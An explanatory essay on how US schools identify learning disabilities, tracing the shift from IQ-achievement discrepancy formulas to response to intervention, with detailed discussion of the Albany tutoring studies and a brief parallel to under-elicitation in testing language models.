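# Response to Intervention: Ruling Out Poor Teaching Before Diagnosing a Learning Disability, and the Same Test for Language Models

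## What a diagnosis of learning disability claims, and how it used to be made

Response to intervention (RTI) is an approach in American special education in which a school gives a struggling child good teaching in steps of rising intensity. The child's progress becomes part of the evidence on whether the child has a learning disability. RTI took hold in the 2000s as an alternative to an older method, which compared a child's IQ with their scores in reading or mathematics. The choice between the methods depends on what a low test score can show, a question that people who test AI language models now face too.

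A seven-year-old who cannot read scores below nine in ten children her age on a standard reading test. Her score is equally consistent with two explanations. She may be unable to learn to read in the ordinary way and need a different kind of teaching for years. Or her teachers may never have properly shown her how letters stand for sounds, and she would catch up within months if someone did. The test measures only what she can read today, which would be the same in either case.

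US federal law, in the U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.8(c)(10)(i)*, defines a specific learning disability as a disorder that affects at least one of the "basic psychological processes" people need to understand or use language. It may show up as difficulty in listening, thinking, speaking, reading, writing, spelling or calculating. The definition excludes learning problems that come mainly from poor sight or hearing, motor disability, intellectual disability, emotional disturbance, or environmental, cultural or economic disadvantage. Nobody can observe a "basic psychological process" directly, so in practice diagnosis relies mostly on what researchers call unexpected underachievement. The RTI Action Network's *Identifying Learning Disabilities in the Context of Response to Intervention* describes this as struggling to learn to read, write or do mathematics although none of the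 conditions that usually interfere with learning is present.

So a diagnosis claims both that the child's achievement is low and that the usual explanations do not account for it. A test can establish the first claim. The second is inferred by ruling out those explanations, and it is only as reliable as the checks used to rule them out.

From the beginning, poor teaching has been one of the explanations to rule out before diagnosing a learning disability. In 1896 the British eye surgeon W. Pringle Morgan published the first case of what doctors now call dyslexia, a specific disability in reading words. His patient was a fourteen-year-old named Percy. Adlof and Hogan (2018), in *Understanding Dyslexia in the Context of Developmental Language Disorders*, quote Morgan's reasons for thinking the case strange. Percy had been at school or under tutors since he was seven, with "the greatest efforts"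 to teach him, and he could still barely spell out words of one syllable. His schoolmaster thought he would be the smartest boy in the school if all lessons were oral. Over the following decades psychologists found a way to measure the kind of intelligence Percy had, but no comparable way to measure the quality of the teaching he had received.

### The IQ-achievement discrepancy

The diagnosis used to rest on a gap between two test scores. The psychologist Marion Monroe proposed an early version in 1932, a "reading index" that compared a child's reading level with the child's mental age and arithmetic. In *Identifying Specific Learning Disabilities*, Zumeta, Zirkel and Danielson (2014) trace the idea from Monroe to Barbara Bateman's 1965 definition, which described a significant discrepancy between a child's estimated potential and actual performance. They then follow it into federal regulations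 in 1977. Funding was part of the reason. When Congress passed the first national special education law in 1975, it capped funding for learning disabilities, based on estimates that 1% to 3% of children had one, until regulations set out a procedure for identifying these disabilities.

Under that procedure, a school team could find a specific learning disability if the child had a "severe discrepancy between achievement and intellectual ability" in at least one of seven areas, such as basic reading skill or mathematics calculation. The rule was still in force when the U.S. Department of Education (1999) reissued the regulations. It also addressed teaching, since the child had to be achieving too little "if provided with learning experiences appropriate for the child's age and ability levels". But only the discrepancy produced a figure, and it became the main test.

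The regulations never fixed how large a gap between IQ and achievement counted as severe, so states and districts set their own thresholds. IQ tests and most achievement tests use the same scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two thirds of children between 85 and 115. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* (Mather and Schneider, 2023) reports that schools typically require a gap of one to two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 points.

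Under a 15-point rule, a child qualifies if their reading score is at least 15 points below their IQ. Ana has an IQ of 100 and a reading score of 80, so her gap is 20 points and she qualifies. Ben has an IQ of 85 and a reading score of 75, so his gap is 10 points and he does not. Ben is the worse reader, but he gets no help under the rule because his IQ is also low, and his reading score is about what would be expected from it.

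That expectation is wrong even on its own terms. Subtracting one score from the other assumes that a child with an IQ of 130 should read at 130 and a child with an IQ of 70 at 70. This would hold only if IQ and reading correlated perfectly. Shepard, in *An Evaluation of the Regression Discrepancy Method for Identifying Children*, pointed out in 1980 that the correlation is more like .6, and that children with high IQs therefore read, on average, less far above the mean than their IQs lie. (Statisticians call this regression to the mean.) The correct expectation is:

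expected reading = 100 + r × (IQ − 100)

where r is the correlation between the two tests. With r = .6, children with an IQ of 130 read at 118 on average, so a perfectly typical one already shows a gap of 12 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a simple 15-point rule would pick out about 40% of children with an IQ of 130, 11% of those with an IQ of 100, and 1% of those with an IQ of 70. It mostly finds bright children.

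Some states wrote the correction into their rules. The Alabama State Department of Education's *Instructions for Using the Regression to the Mean Predicted Achievement Model* (2022) tell examiners to look up the predicted score for the child's IQ and to require an obtained score at least 16 points lower. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Regression Formula for Calculating Significant Discrepancy Scores* (2000) divides the gap between the predicted and obtained scores by the standard deviation of reading scores among children of the same IQ, which is 15 × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two tests. Examiners who do not know r use .62. The result must be above 1.75, a cutoff meant to identify the 4% of children who score furthest below their predicted scores.

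The table applies three rules to Ana, Ben and Cara. Cara has an IQ of 130 and a reading score of 110, which is above average. The second rule uses Alabama's cut-off and assumes a correlation of .6. The third uses Wisconsin's formula with its default correlation of .62.

| Child | IQ | Reading | Simple gap, cut-off 15 | Shortfall from expected reading, cut-off 16 | Shortfall in units of spread, cut-off 1.75 |
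|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 80 | 20: qualifies | 20: qualifies | 1.70: does not |
| Ben | 85 | 75 | 10: does not | 16: qualifies | 1.33: does not |
| Cara | 130 | 110 | 20: qualifies | 8: does not | 0.73: does not |

After the regression correction, Cara no longer counts as having a disability, because her apparent disability was an artefact of subtracting one score from another. The correction does not settle what to do about Ana and Ben, who are both poor readers. Whether either counts as having a disability depends on which state's formula the school uses.

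Measurement error makes this worse. Psychologists express a test's precision as its reliability, roughly the correlation between a child's scores on two equivalent versions, where 1 would mean no error at all. On this scale the error variance of a test with reliability r is 15² × (1 − r). Subtracting one score from another adds the two error variances, so the standard error of the gap is:

15 × √(2 − r1 − r2)

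With an excellent IQ test (reliability .95) and a good reading test (reliability .90), the difference between a child's two scores has a standard error of 15 × √.15, or about 6 points. Under a 15-point rule, a child whose true gap is 10 points will qualify by chance about one time in five, and a child whose true gap is 20 points will miss out just as often. Shepard also distrusts difference scores because subtraction cancels what the two tests measure in common, which is much of what they measure reliably. If the tests correlate at .6, the difference has a reliability of only about .81.

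### The evidence against it

A better formula and longer tests could have fixed some of these problems. The more damaging research tested whether the gap, however a school measures it, identifies a distinct kind of child. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* states the underlying assumption that poor readers who meet the discrepancy criterion read badly for different reasons from those who do not.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, tested this by comparing the two groups of poor readers. Hoskyn and Swanson (2000) combined 19 studies and expressed each difference as an effect size, the distance between the group averages in standard deviations. The groups scored similarly on skills close to word reading, with effect sizes of .25 for reading made-up words and −.06 for the speed of naming familiar items. The children with higher IQs did better on vocabulary (.55) and grammar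 (.87). Stuebing and colleagues (2002) combined 46 studies. Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence-Based Assessment of Learning Disabilities in Children and Adolescents*, describe the differences in both meta-analyses as negligible to small at best.

That summary is too strong for Hoskyn and Swanson's vocabulary and grammar figures, since .87 is a large difference by any usual standard. But the way researchers formed the groups would lead us to expect such a difference. IQ tests commonly include vocabulary, so sorting poor readers by IQ partly sorts them by language, and Hoskyn and Swanson found that the effects grew with the gap in verbal IQ. The near-zero results matter more, because they concern the skills that fail when a child cannot read words.

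The distinction does not seem to predict who would benefit from help, which might have been a reason for schools to keep it. *Differentiating between difficult-to-remediate and readily remediated poor readers* (2000) reports that IQ scores did not separate poor readers who improved readily with extra teaching from those who were hard to help. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia?* gives the example of two children who both score 85 in reading, one with an IQ of 110 and the other with an IQ of 99. A discrepancy rule might give a reading programme only to the child with the higher IQ, though both would probably benefit.

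Diagnoses were also unstable near the cut-off. Reading scores form a smooth curve with no natural break between disabled and ordinary readers, so any line falls among children who are nearly alike. Fletcher and colleagues report work by Francis and others, published in 2005, which found that when the line was drawn on a single test, up to 35% of cases moved across it when children took the same test again or an equivalent one. This happened in both real and simulated data, and discrepancies between two tests had similar problems. Such instability hardly matters in a study that compares group averages, but it can decide whether an individual child gets special education.

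Parents and legislators heard a simpler complaint from critics, who called the discrepancy a "wait-to-fail" model. A six-year-old cannot fall 15 or 20 points behind in reading when her classmates have barely started, so the school had to wait, often for years, until the gap was large enough. Mather and Schneider note that a child is unlikely to show such a gap in the first two years of school, when help would do the most good. They add that the gap can shrink again later. Children who read little learn fewer words and less general knowledge, and IQ tests measure both, so the disability gradually lowers their IQ scores.

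The rule also did not keep the category small. Zumeta and colleagues put the prevalence of specific learning disability at about 6.1% in 2000–2001, against the 1% to 3% that Congress had planned for. They report several possible explanations, including that the early estimates may have been too low, or that schools may have been applying the label without checking for other causes of low achievement, such as poor teaching.

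### What IQ tests are still good for

The discrepancy procedure was at least an attempt to measure what the definition describes. If a learning disability is underachievement that intelligence does not explain, diagnosing one requires assessing intelligence, and a test does that better than a teacher's impression. Mather and Schneider make this case, arguing that the procedure provides a standard method for directly assessing whether underachievement is unexpected, and that the same testing can identify or rule out other conditions, such as an intellectual disability, that call for different help.

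There is some evidence on this side too. *Test of the definition of learning disability* (2005) applied an IQ-achievement definition that identified 312 children, 66% of the sample. It reports that the definition did not over-identify children with high IQs, on the grounds that every child identified had at least one achievement score below 100. That is a weak safeguard, since half of all children score below 100. More usefully, only 7% of the children qualified on an achievement score in the 90s, and parents and teachers had rated those children as having learning problems. Some bright children with middling scores are struggling, and a rule based on low achievement alone would miss them.

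The commentary with the two children reading at 85 also allows that a discrepancy definition may work well in research that aims to find people whose reading problem is puzzling. That seems right, because an IQ score is relevant to whether a reading problem is puzzling, though much less relevant to whether a child should get help with it.

None of these formulas includes a term for teaching, so they don't help with the seven-year-old. If her IQ is 100 and her reading score is 80 because her school taught reading badly, her gap is exactly the same as Ana's. Shepard pointed out in 1980 that long absence from school, or a curriculum that neglects basic skills, could produce the same profile as a disability. She also noted that the best available method for finding children with learning disabilities was identical to one that school counsellors had used for twenty years to find children who were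 not trying.

### Response to intervention in outline

Discrepancy formulas don't test whether a child's reading problem comes from inadequate instruction. According to the IRIS Center's *The Response-to-Intervention Approach (RTI)*, the discrepancy model is meant to rule out low intellectual ability as the cause, while RTI is meant to rule out inadequate instruction. RTI does this by providing adequate instruction and checking whether the child's reading improves.

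Details vary between schools, but the process usually begins with universal screening, in which every child in a year group takes a short test and the school notes who seems at risk. All children receive Tier 1, which is ordinary class teaching with methods that research supports. Children who make too little progress there move to Tier 2, which adds help, usually in small groups. Those who still lag move to Tier 3, which is more intensive and more individual. Throughout, teachers use short, frequent tests, often weekly, to check the skill they are teaching, which is called progress monitoring. A child whose progress falls below a set criterion is called a "non-responder" or "inadequate responder".

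The IRIS Center describes two ways to decide, at the end of RTI, whether a child qualifies for special education. Some states or districts use the monitoring data alone, while others follow with a short or comprehensive evaluation. Fletcher and colleagues favour RTI but hold that it cannot be the sole criterion. Mather and Schneider quote the Department of Education as saying that the process does not replace a comprehensive evaluation.

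RTI keeps more of the old method than its advocates sometimes suggest. Fletcher and colleagues call it a variation on the discrepancy model, with a gap between expected and actual learning in place of the gap between IQ and reading. It still needs a cut-off, and the cut-off is still arbitrary. The statistical gain comes from repetition. Ten short tests over ten weeks give a steadier estimate of where a child stands than one long test does, and they also show whether she is learning, which a single test cannot show at all. (Shepard's proposal for steadying the discrepancy was to test each child four times. Fletcher and colleagues reckon that at 10 to 12 hours of testing per child.)

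Response to Intervention also gives better evidence about why a child is struggling. If the seven-year-old gets several months of good small-group teaching and learns to read, poor teaching was probably the trouble. If she does not catch up but classmates given the same teaching do, her difficulty is unexpected in a way that no IQ score could establish. An experiment that used tutoring as a diagnostic test gave this reasoning its best-known support, and a 2004 federal law allowed schools to act on it. Its weak point is that the small-group teaching has to be good, because a child's failure to learn from a bad Tier 2 group is no better evidence of a disability than her failure to learn from a bad class.

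### False positives and false negatives

Any procedure for identifying disabilities can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a diagnosis of disability in a child who would have learned under good teaching. A false negative is a failure to identify a real disability, or a delay in identifying it. Delay counts as an error because a child whose school recognises her disability at ten has gone without the right help since she was six.

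Shepard used invented figures to show how badly a fallible test performs when the condition is rare. Suppose 5 children in 100 have a learning disability and the test labels 5 in 100. In her example there are three errors for every correct identification, which works out at 2 children correctly labelled, 3 wrongly labelled and 3 missed. If the cut-off is relaxed so that the test labels 10 children, and the ratio of errors stays the same, the test finds 3 of the 5 and misses only 2, but it wrongly labels 7. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only a more valid test can reduce both.

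She advised confirming every discrepancy with another pair of tests at another time, which reduces the number of children who qualify by luck but also misses more of those who should qualify. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the child with a true gap of 10 points qualifies about one time in 25 instead of one in five, but the child with a true gap of 20 points misses out more than one time in three instead of one in five.

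RTI can also produce both errors. If a school mistakes poor teaching for good, its non-responders will include false positives, children who only needed a better teacher. A school that keeps adding months of intervention to be sure protects children from a wrong label, but the ones with real disabilities become false negatives while they wait.

Testers of language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, face the same ambiguity. A model that fails a test in arithmetic or planning may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but have been given a confusing prompt and only one attempt. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers may word the instructions better, include worked examples, provide tools such as a calculator, allow more attempts, or train the model further on that kind of task. Under-elicitation is testing with too little of this, or with the wrong kind,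 so that the score understates the ability. Finding that a model cannot do something it can do is a false positive, and missing a real inability is a false negative. As with the seven-year-old's reading score, the tester cannot tell from the failed test alone whether the ability is missing, and has to test again with better elicitation.

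## The Albany tutoring study: teaching used as a diagnostic test

In 1987 the New Zealand reading researcher Marie Clay objected that almost every study of reading disability had ignored the teaching its subjects had received. The psychologist Vellutino, whose own earlier work had this flaw, quotes her argument at length (Vellutino, 2010). Clay compared a child who falls behind because of illness, missed school or an emotional problem with one who has a slight brain dysfunction. Both practise ineffective ways of reading for years, which Clay called "learning to be learning disabled", and by the time a psychologist meets them, their reading looks much the same.

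Further testing does not solve the problem, because many of the diagnostic tests involve letters, spellings or words. A ten-year-old has learned to respond to these over five years of lessons, good or bad. If poor readers are slow at naming letters, the slowness may have caused their reading trouble or resulted from it.

Clay proposed teaching first and diagnosing afterwards. She had devised Reading Recovery, a one-to-one tutoring programme for struggling beginning readers. She expected it to keep children out of remedial education if their difficulties came from events in their lives, or if they had organic problems but could still learn to read. She assumed that the small group left for specialists would still include children with either kind of difficulty.

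Her article reached Vellutino while he and his colleagues in Albany, New York, were preparing a grant proposal for a large tutoring study, and they adopted her reasoning. *Cognitive Profiles of Difficult-to-Remediate and Readily Remediated Poor Readers* (Vellutino, Scanlon and colleagues, 1996) describes tutoring as a "first cut" diagnostic, a way to begin separating children who lacked experience or good teaching from children with a basic cognitive weakness.

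### How the study worked

The team recruited 1,407 kindergartners, aged about five, from 17 schools in middle- to upper-middle-class districts around Albany. It tested their language, memory, vision, attention and early knowledge of print before most of them had begun to read, which partly answers Clay's objection. In November of first grade, teachers rated the reading of 1,284 of these children on a scale from 1 to 5. About 15% got the lowest rating.

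To count as a poor reader, a child with that rating also had to score at or below the 15th percentile nationally on a test of real words or made-up words. Made-up words test whether children can turn letters into sounds, because they can't have memorised them. The child also needed an IQ of at least 90 on the verbal or nonverbal scale, and the team applied the usual exclusions. About 9% of the children rated, 118 in all, qualified. They would have counted as reading disabled under most definitions then in use. For comparison, the team chose 65 normal readers from the same classrooms.

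The team randomly assigned 76 of the poor readers to tutoring, while the other 42 received whatever help their schools provided. Tutoring took half an hour a day for about 15 weeks, typically 70 to 80 sessions. Children spent about half of each session reading connected text. Tutors divided the rest between learning words by sight, hearing the separate sounds in words, sounding words out and writing, depending on what the child needed. All 14 tutors had teaching certificates and took a 30-hour seminar beforehand. They taped every session. To check that tutors were teaching as trained, one of the programme's developers reviewed a random tenth of the sessions and discussed them with the tutors.

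### How many poor readers were left

The team measured results on a composite of the two word-reading tests. The table shows how many children scored in each national percentile band at the end of first grade, after one semester of help.

| Help received | 15th or below | 16th–30th | 31st–45th | Above 45th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily tutoring by the project | 12 (16%) | 13 (17%) | 17 (22%) | 34 (45%) | 76 |
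| Tutoring by the school, several days a week | 4 (25%) | 1 (6%) | 4 (25%) | 7 (44%) | 16 |
| Small groups at school | 7 (27%) | 5 (19%) | 9 (35%) | 5 (19%) | 26 |

So 51 of the 76 tutored children, or 67%, were above the 30th percentile, which the team treated as within the average range. To estimate how many "disabled" readers would remain if every poor reader had this tutoring, multiply the original 9.2% by the share of tutored children who were still behind:

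9.2% × 25/76 = 3.0% (30th percentile as the cut-off)

9.2% × 12/76 = 1.5% (15th percentile as the cut-off)

These figures became the study's best-known result, but they have a weakness in that the 9% and the 1.5% are based on different criteria. A child entered the study with a low score on either of two tests, but counted as still disabled only with a low score on the composite. The tutored children averaged about the 16th percentile on that composite before tutoring began, so many of them must already have been above the 15th percentile. Regression to the mean would also have raised their scores somewhat on a second test.

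The 42 children left to their schools give a better idea of what the tutoring itself achieved. After a semester, 25 of them (60%) were also above the 30th percentile, and 11 (26%) were at or below the 15th. The same multiplication gives 3.7% at or below the 30th percentile and 2.4% at or below the 15th. Most of the drop from 9% therefore happened without the project's tutors. Good teaching may still have contributed, because all these children were getting some kind of help and a few schools had deliberately copied the project's methods. But the study had no group without extra help, so it can't separate the effect of help in general from the effect of measuring the children twice.

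Vellutino and colleagues compared their tutoring mainly with the school small groups. The tutoring put significantly more children above the 45th percentile, but the difference at the 30th percentile (67% against 54%) could have been due to chance. They concluded that even small-group help can bring most poor readers into the average range if it comes early enough.

### What separated fast learners from slow ones

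In the second part of the analysis, the team fitted a straight line to each tutored child's reading scores from kindergarten to the autumn of second grade. The slope measured how fast the child was learning. Two children had left the study, so the team ranked the remaining 74 by slope and divided them into four roughly equal groups. The table shows the average for each group, with normal readers of average IQ in the last row.

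| Group | IQ | Words read before tutoring | Percentile before tutoring | End of first grade | Autumn of second grade | End of second grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest quarter | 101 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| Second slowest | 102 | 7 | 14 | 29 | 17 | 28 |
| Second fastest | 106 | 12 | 19 | 48 | 36 | 44 |
| Fastest quarter | 106 | 12 | 22 | 63 | 60 | 64 |
| Normal readers | 107 | 37 | 72 | 74 | 70 | 75 |

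IQ hardly differed between the groups, but the study had admitted only children with an IQ of at least 90 on one scale, so it could not show whether a much lower IQ would have mattered. The groups differed most clearly in phonological skills, which involve the sounds of words and include picking out separate sounds, finding names quickly and holding words in memory. In kindergarten, long before the tutoring, the slowest quarter scored 2.9 standard deviations below normal readers in naming letters, and the fastest quarter 1.5 below. On a test of learning names for unfamiliar symbols, the figures were 2.1 and 1.0. In first grade, the slowest quarter took much longer than normal readers to name rows of letters, while the fastest quarter was about level with them. The slowest and fastest quarters did not differ significantly on visual tests.

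This pattern supports the theory that weak phonological skills cause many reading disabilities, in children whose recent teaching the researchers knew about. But the most direct kindergarten test of hearing sounds in words did not distinguish the slowest quarter from the fastest. Knowledge of letter names did, but parents teach letter names, so the problem Clay described, confusing experience with ability, returns at an earlier age. The team also gave the first-grade tests between February and May, during the tutoring, so some children may have named letters faster because they were already learning to read.

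The negative findings are weaker than the positive ones. In first grade, the slowest quarter was half a standard deviation below normal readers in vocabulary, while the fastest quarter was level with them. That difference was not significant, but with only 19 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a real one. Vellutino and colleagues also expected few vocabulary problems in a sample from well-off districts. In *Avoiding the Devastating Downward Spiral*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, the psychologist Joseph Torgesen describes a second large group of at-risk children. They come mostly from poorer or minority families and have weaker vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as well as weak phonological skills. Torgesen thinks these children can also reach average word reading with the right support, but they need teaching in more than word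 reading. The Albany sample probably contained few of them.

### Does the response reveal the cause?

Vellutino and colleagues concluded that limited experience or inadequate teaching had held back most of the poor readers, and that some of the slowest learners probably had a phonological weakness of constitutional origin. The progress data alone are not enough to support either conclusion.

A child who catches up under tutoring was able to learn, but that doesn't show her earlier teaching was bad, just as relief from aspirin doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. The normal readers sat in the same classrooms and averaged the 72nd percentile, so the ordinary lessons worked for some children. The child who caught up may have had less practice at home, or a mild weakness that daily tutoring could overcome and class teaching could not. The team partly allows for this by treating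 reading ability as a continuum, and it reports that even the quarter of tutored children who improved fastest tended to score below normal readers on most of the cognitive tests.

The team formed its groups by ranking the children, so there would have been a slowest quarter even if every child had done well. The slowest quarter still gained 17 words on the real-word test during the semester of tutoring, compared with 10 for normal readers and 28 for the fastest quarter. On made-up words they gained only about 5, compared with 14 for the fastest quarter, which fits the idea of a specific difficulty with letters and sounds.

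They also started further behind, reading 4 words on average while the two faster groups read 12, so their slow growth may only have reflected this late start. The team replied that if experience were the whole explanation, the children furthest behind should have gained at least as much as the others once they had good teaching, but they gained less. It added that all four groups had begun at about the same level on made-up words. I don't think this settles the matter. The first argument is doubtful because children who already know some words and letters may get more out of the same lesson. The similar scores on made-up words may not mean the groups knew the same amount, because all four scored close to zero, and a test that everyone fails can hide differences.

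The gains were not stable either. Over the summer after first grade, with no tutoring, the slowest quarter fell from the 20th percentile to the 5th, below where it had begun. Some of this drop comes from the method, since the autumn scores helped determine the groups and children who tested badly then were more likely to be placed in the slowest quarter. But the two middle groups also lost ground. The estimates of 3% and 1.5% use the June scores. The four groups' averages and spreads in autumn suggest that a count then would have left roughly 5% of all children at or below the 30th percentile and 3% at or below the 15th.

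Vellutino later found that a child's gain on made-up words during the first semester of tutoring, together with the change over the summer, accounted for 29% to 40% of the differences in real-word reading at the end of second, third and fourth grade, after allowing for starting scores. First-grade IQ accounted for almost none. A school that wants to know how a child responds to teaching should probably test again a few months after the teaching stops.

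Vellutino also endorses a more basic objection from his colleague Peter Johnston, who argues that when a child is not learning, this is first of all evidence that the teaching is not yet right for that child. Torgesen describes an experiment with at-risk children that supports Johnston. Only the most explicit of three programmes improved word reading more than no special help, so a child who made no progress in either of the other two might have learned in the third. But taken to its limit, Johnston's argument would rule out ever finding a disability, because there is always some other teaching to try. It is more defensible to claim only that a child did not learn enough from a particular programme, in a particular amount, while most similar children did.

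### Starting in kindergarten

*Response to Intervention as a Vehicle for Distinguishing Between Children* (Vellutino, Scanlon and colleagues, 2006) describes the same group's second project, which had new children and an earlier start. The researchers identified at-risk children on entry to kindergarten and gave half of them small-group help during the year. Children who still had difficulties at the start of first grade received either daily one-to-one tutoring from the project or whatever their schools offered. The researchers followed all the children to the end of third grade.

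In Vellutino's 2010 account, children were "at risk" if they scored at or below the 30th percentile in naming letters. The kindergarten help was half an hour twice a week in groups of three. Of 117 children who received the project's help, 72 needed none after kindergarten and stayed at least in the average range through third grade. The other 45 went on to daily tutoring, and 26 of them read at an average level or better at the end of first, second and third grade. In total, 98 of the 117 children (84%) read at an average level or better through third grade.

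The remaining 19 children also scored in the low average to average range at the end of first grade, after a full year of tutoring. By the end of second grade they had dropped below average, and they remained there a year later. A school that made its decision when the tutoring ended would have counted all 45 children as successes, and 19 of them would have been false negatives.

In the second project, the 19 children and the 26 who kept up had similar reading scores at the beginning of first grade, but their gains during that year predicted their later reading. Gains in real-word reading accounted for 44% of the differences in reading made-up words at the end of second grade and 54% at the end of third. So a slow response doesn't just reflect a low starting score, at least among children who have already had a year of extra help.

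### Other estimates and other countries

Torgesen made the other widely used estimate of how many children still read poorly after good teaching. He reviewed five studies of prevention and concluded that the best methods then available, if schools applied them broadly, would leave between 2% and 6% of children with inadequate word reading in first and second grade. He called these children "treatment resisters". The range overlaps with the Albany figures, especially the rough autumn count, but the estimates are less comparable than they look, because each depends on which children received help, what the help was and what the researchers counted as inadequate reading. It seems safe to say that a few per cent of children still read poorly after good early teaching. A more exact figure would require an agreed criterion for inadequate reading.

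Reviews of children who respond poorly to teaching broadly support the Albany profile. *Neuroimaging of Reading Intervention* summarises a review by Al Otaiba and Fuchs, which found that most of these children had weak phonological awareness, the ability to notice and handle the sounds in words. Some had problems with verbal ability, behaviour or general development. Later meta-analyses found that naming speed, memory and IQ also influenced children's response. IQ may therefore matter a little more across many studies than it did in Albany's narrow sample.

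It is less clear how useful these profiles are for prediction. Lorusso, Borasio and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Response to Neuropsychological Intervention in Developmental Dyslexia*, cite a meta-analysis in which phonological awareness and naming speed accounted for about 20% to 25% of the variation in children's response. They also cite work in which cognitive measures predicted little once researchers controlled for initial reading ability. A school that already knows how well a child reads may learn little more from a long cognitive assessment.

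Lorusso and colleagues' own study, in Italy, shows how much the profile of non-responders can depend on the treatment. They looked back at 145 children with diagnosed dyslexia, aged 7 to 15, who had completed 32 sessions over four months. The treatment flashed words to one side of the child's field of vision to train one half of the brain. The researchers call the theory behind it outdated but consider the treatment effective. Children improved by about one standard deviation on average, and those who improved by less than a quarter of a standard deviation counted as non-responders. The children whose reading did not respond tended to have mild reading problems and severe writing problems, whereas in Albany the children who learned most slowly had been the weakest readers at the start. Part of this contrast may come from children with mild problems having less room to improve, but it is still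 a reason to doubt that "non-responder" describes a fixed type of child.

Medda, Barbosa and colleagues tried a much shorter programme in Brazil, described in *Response to intervention as an identification strategy of the risk for dyslexia* (2024). Brazilian public schools, where large classes make individual help difficult, often refer struggling pupils directly to specialists. The researchers worry that this produces false positives. They taught 30 children aged 8 to 11, in groups of five, in 12 weekly two-hour sessions. They then used each child's improvement and errors to sort 12 into a group at risk of dyslexia and 18 into a group with other difficulties.

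The at-risk group gained less in reading speed and accuracy, but the researchers had used those same measures to sort the children, so this is weak evidence that the sorting worked. The researchers also defined a low response as the bottom quarter of improvement within their own sample, so some children had to fall into it on any given measure. Only a later follow-up, or a measure not used in the sorting, could show whether the 12 children really differ from the 18.

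### Dynamic assessment, an older relative

Psychologists were building teaching into tests well before RTI. In dynamic assessment, the examiner helps the child during the test and observes what the child can do with that help. *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument*, which presents an Italian test for first-graders, traces the idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with guidance. In the common test-teach-retest format, the examiner tests the child without help, teaches the skill and tests again. Two children who fail the first test may perform very differently on the second.

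In *Dynamic assessment and response to intervention*, Grigorenko (2009) concludes that the two approaches belong to one family of methods because both combine assessment and intervention in a single activity. According to *Dynamic Assessment and Its Implications for RTI Models*, both approaches assume that conventional tests work badly for children with diverse educational and cultural backgrounds, that what a child could do with adequate teaching matters more than what she can do now, and that assessment results should help decide what to teach her next.

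The main practical difference is that the Albany tutoring took 15 weeks, while a dynamic test can take just one or two sittings. *Dyslexia, the Amsterdam Way* describes one that asks children to learn an artificial script, which the researchers used to predict how children with dyslexia would respond to treatment. Because the script is invented, no child has already had good or bad lessons in it. The Albany kindergarten test of unfamiliar symbols was similar. The examiner taught the symbols' names and corrected mistakes as the child went along, and it was one of the few kindergarten tests that separated the slowest quarter from the fastest.

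If short tests of this kind predicted progress well enough, schools could give intensive help to the children who need it without waiting for them to fail in a less intensive programme first. *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* tested this with 134 first-graders who had made too little progress in ordinary lessons, comparing their scores on a dynamic test of sounding out words with their weekly progress over 14 weeks of small-group tutoring. But a short test only predicts how a child will respond to teaching. It can't show whether she will keep what she learns over a summer, and both Albany projects got some of their most useful information from seeing whether children did.

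Grigorenko advises advocates of RTI to study the frustrations of the older field as well as its successes. Both fields have difficulty deciding how far to standardise the help. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, in *Dynamic assessment*, distinguish dynamic testing from dynamic assessment proper. In dynamic testing, which mainly interests academic psychologists, the examiner keeps conditions the same so that scores are comparable. In dynamic assessment proper, which is the clinical version, the examiner adapts the prompts to the child and uses the results to plan teaching. The Albany tutors adapted their lessons, so two children with the same final score had not had quite the same teaching. A fixed programme would have made the children easier to compare, but some who failed in it might have learned from a tutor who could change the lesson.

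## The 2004 US law: no finding of disability where poor teaching is the cause

The idea of checking the teaching before judging the child reached US policy before the Albany study began. In the 1970s, schools placed Black children and boys in classes for mild intellectual disability at higher rates than other children. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a panel to find out why. Kirby Heller, Wayne Holtzman and Samuel Messick edited the panel's 1982 report, *Placing Children in Special Education*.

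The panel proposed that before anyone tested a child individually, the school should have evidence that its curriculum worked for children of similar background, that the child had attended effectively taught lessons and still not learned the material, and that staff had tried another approach. The panel also held that a school could justify a special class only if children learned more there than they would in an ordinary one. The report was mostly about intellectual disability, but its reasoning fits learning disabilities at least as well, since that diagnosis depends on ruling out other explanations.

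Congress wrote a weak version of the idea into law in 1997. It barred schools from finding that a child had a disability if the determinant factor was "lack of instruction in reading or math". Almost any school could satisfy this, because a child who has attended first grade has had some instruction in reading.

### From a research summit to an Act of Congress

Around 2000 the Department of Education's special education office started a Learning Disabilities Initiative, which commissioned research reviews and brought researchers together at a summit in 2001. Kavale, Kauffman and colleagues quote its main conclusions in *Response-to-Intervention*, a hostile analysis from 2008. According to a consensus statement, an IQ-achievement discrepancy was neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying a learning disability, and response to good intervention was the most promising alternative. A minority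 defended the discrepancy as an appropriate marker. The psychologist Frank Gresham worded the new rule most carefully, suggesting that schools might diagnose children who fail to respond to "empirically validated treatments implemented with integrity".

In 2002, a commission on special education appointed by President George W. Bush concluded that schools were misidentifying children on a large scale, and that many of those in special education were "instructional casualties", children whom schools had failed to teach. It also wanted schools to act before children failed. Kavale and colleagues see a contradiction between that aim and the complaint about misidentification, because the earlier a school identifies children, the less evidence it has and the more false positives it will produce. This is a good objection to early labels, but a much weaker one if an early warning leads only to extra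 reading lessons, since a child who didn't need them loses little.

Sharon Vaughn and Lynn Fuchs set out the case for RTI to researchers in 2003, in *Redefining Learning Disabilities as Inadequate Response to Instruction*. They expected RTI to let schools help children earlier, based on risk, without first having to prove a deficit. They also thought bias would have less effect on which children were chosen, and that the same tests would help teachers plan lessons. Their concerns included whether there were enough tested interventions and trained staff. Three years later they called RTI necessary but not sufficient for identifying learning disabilities.

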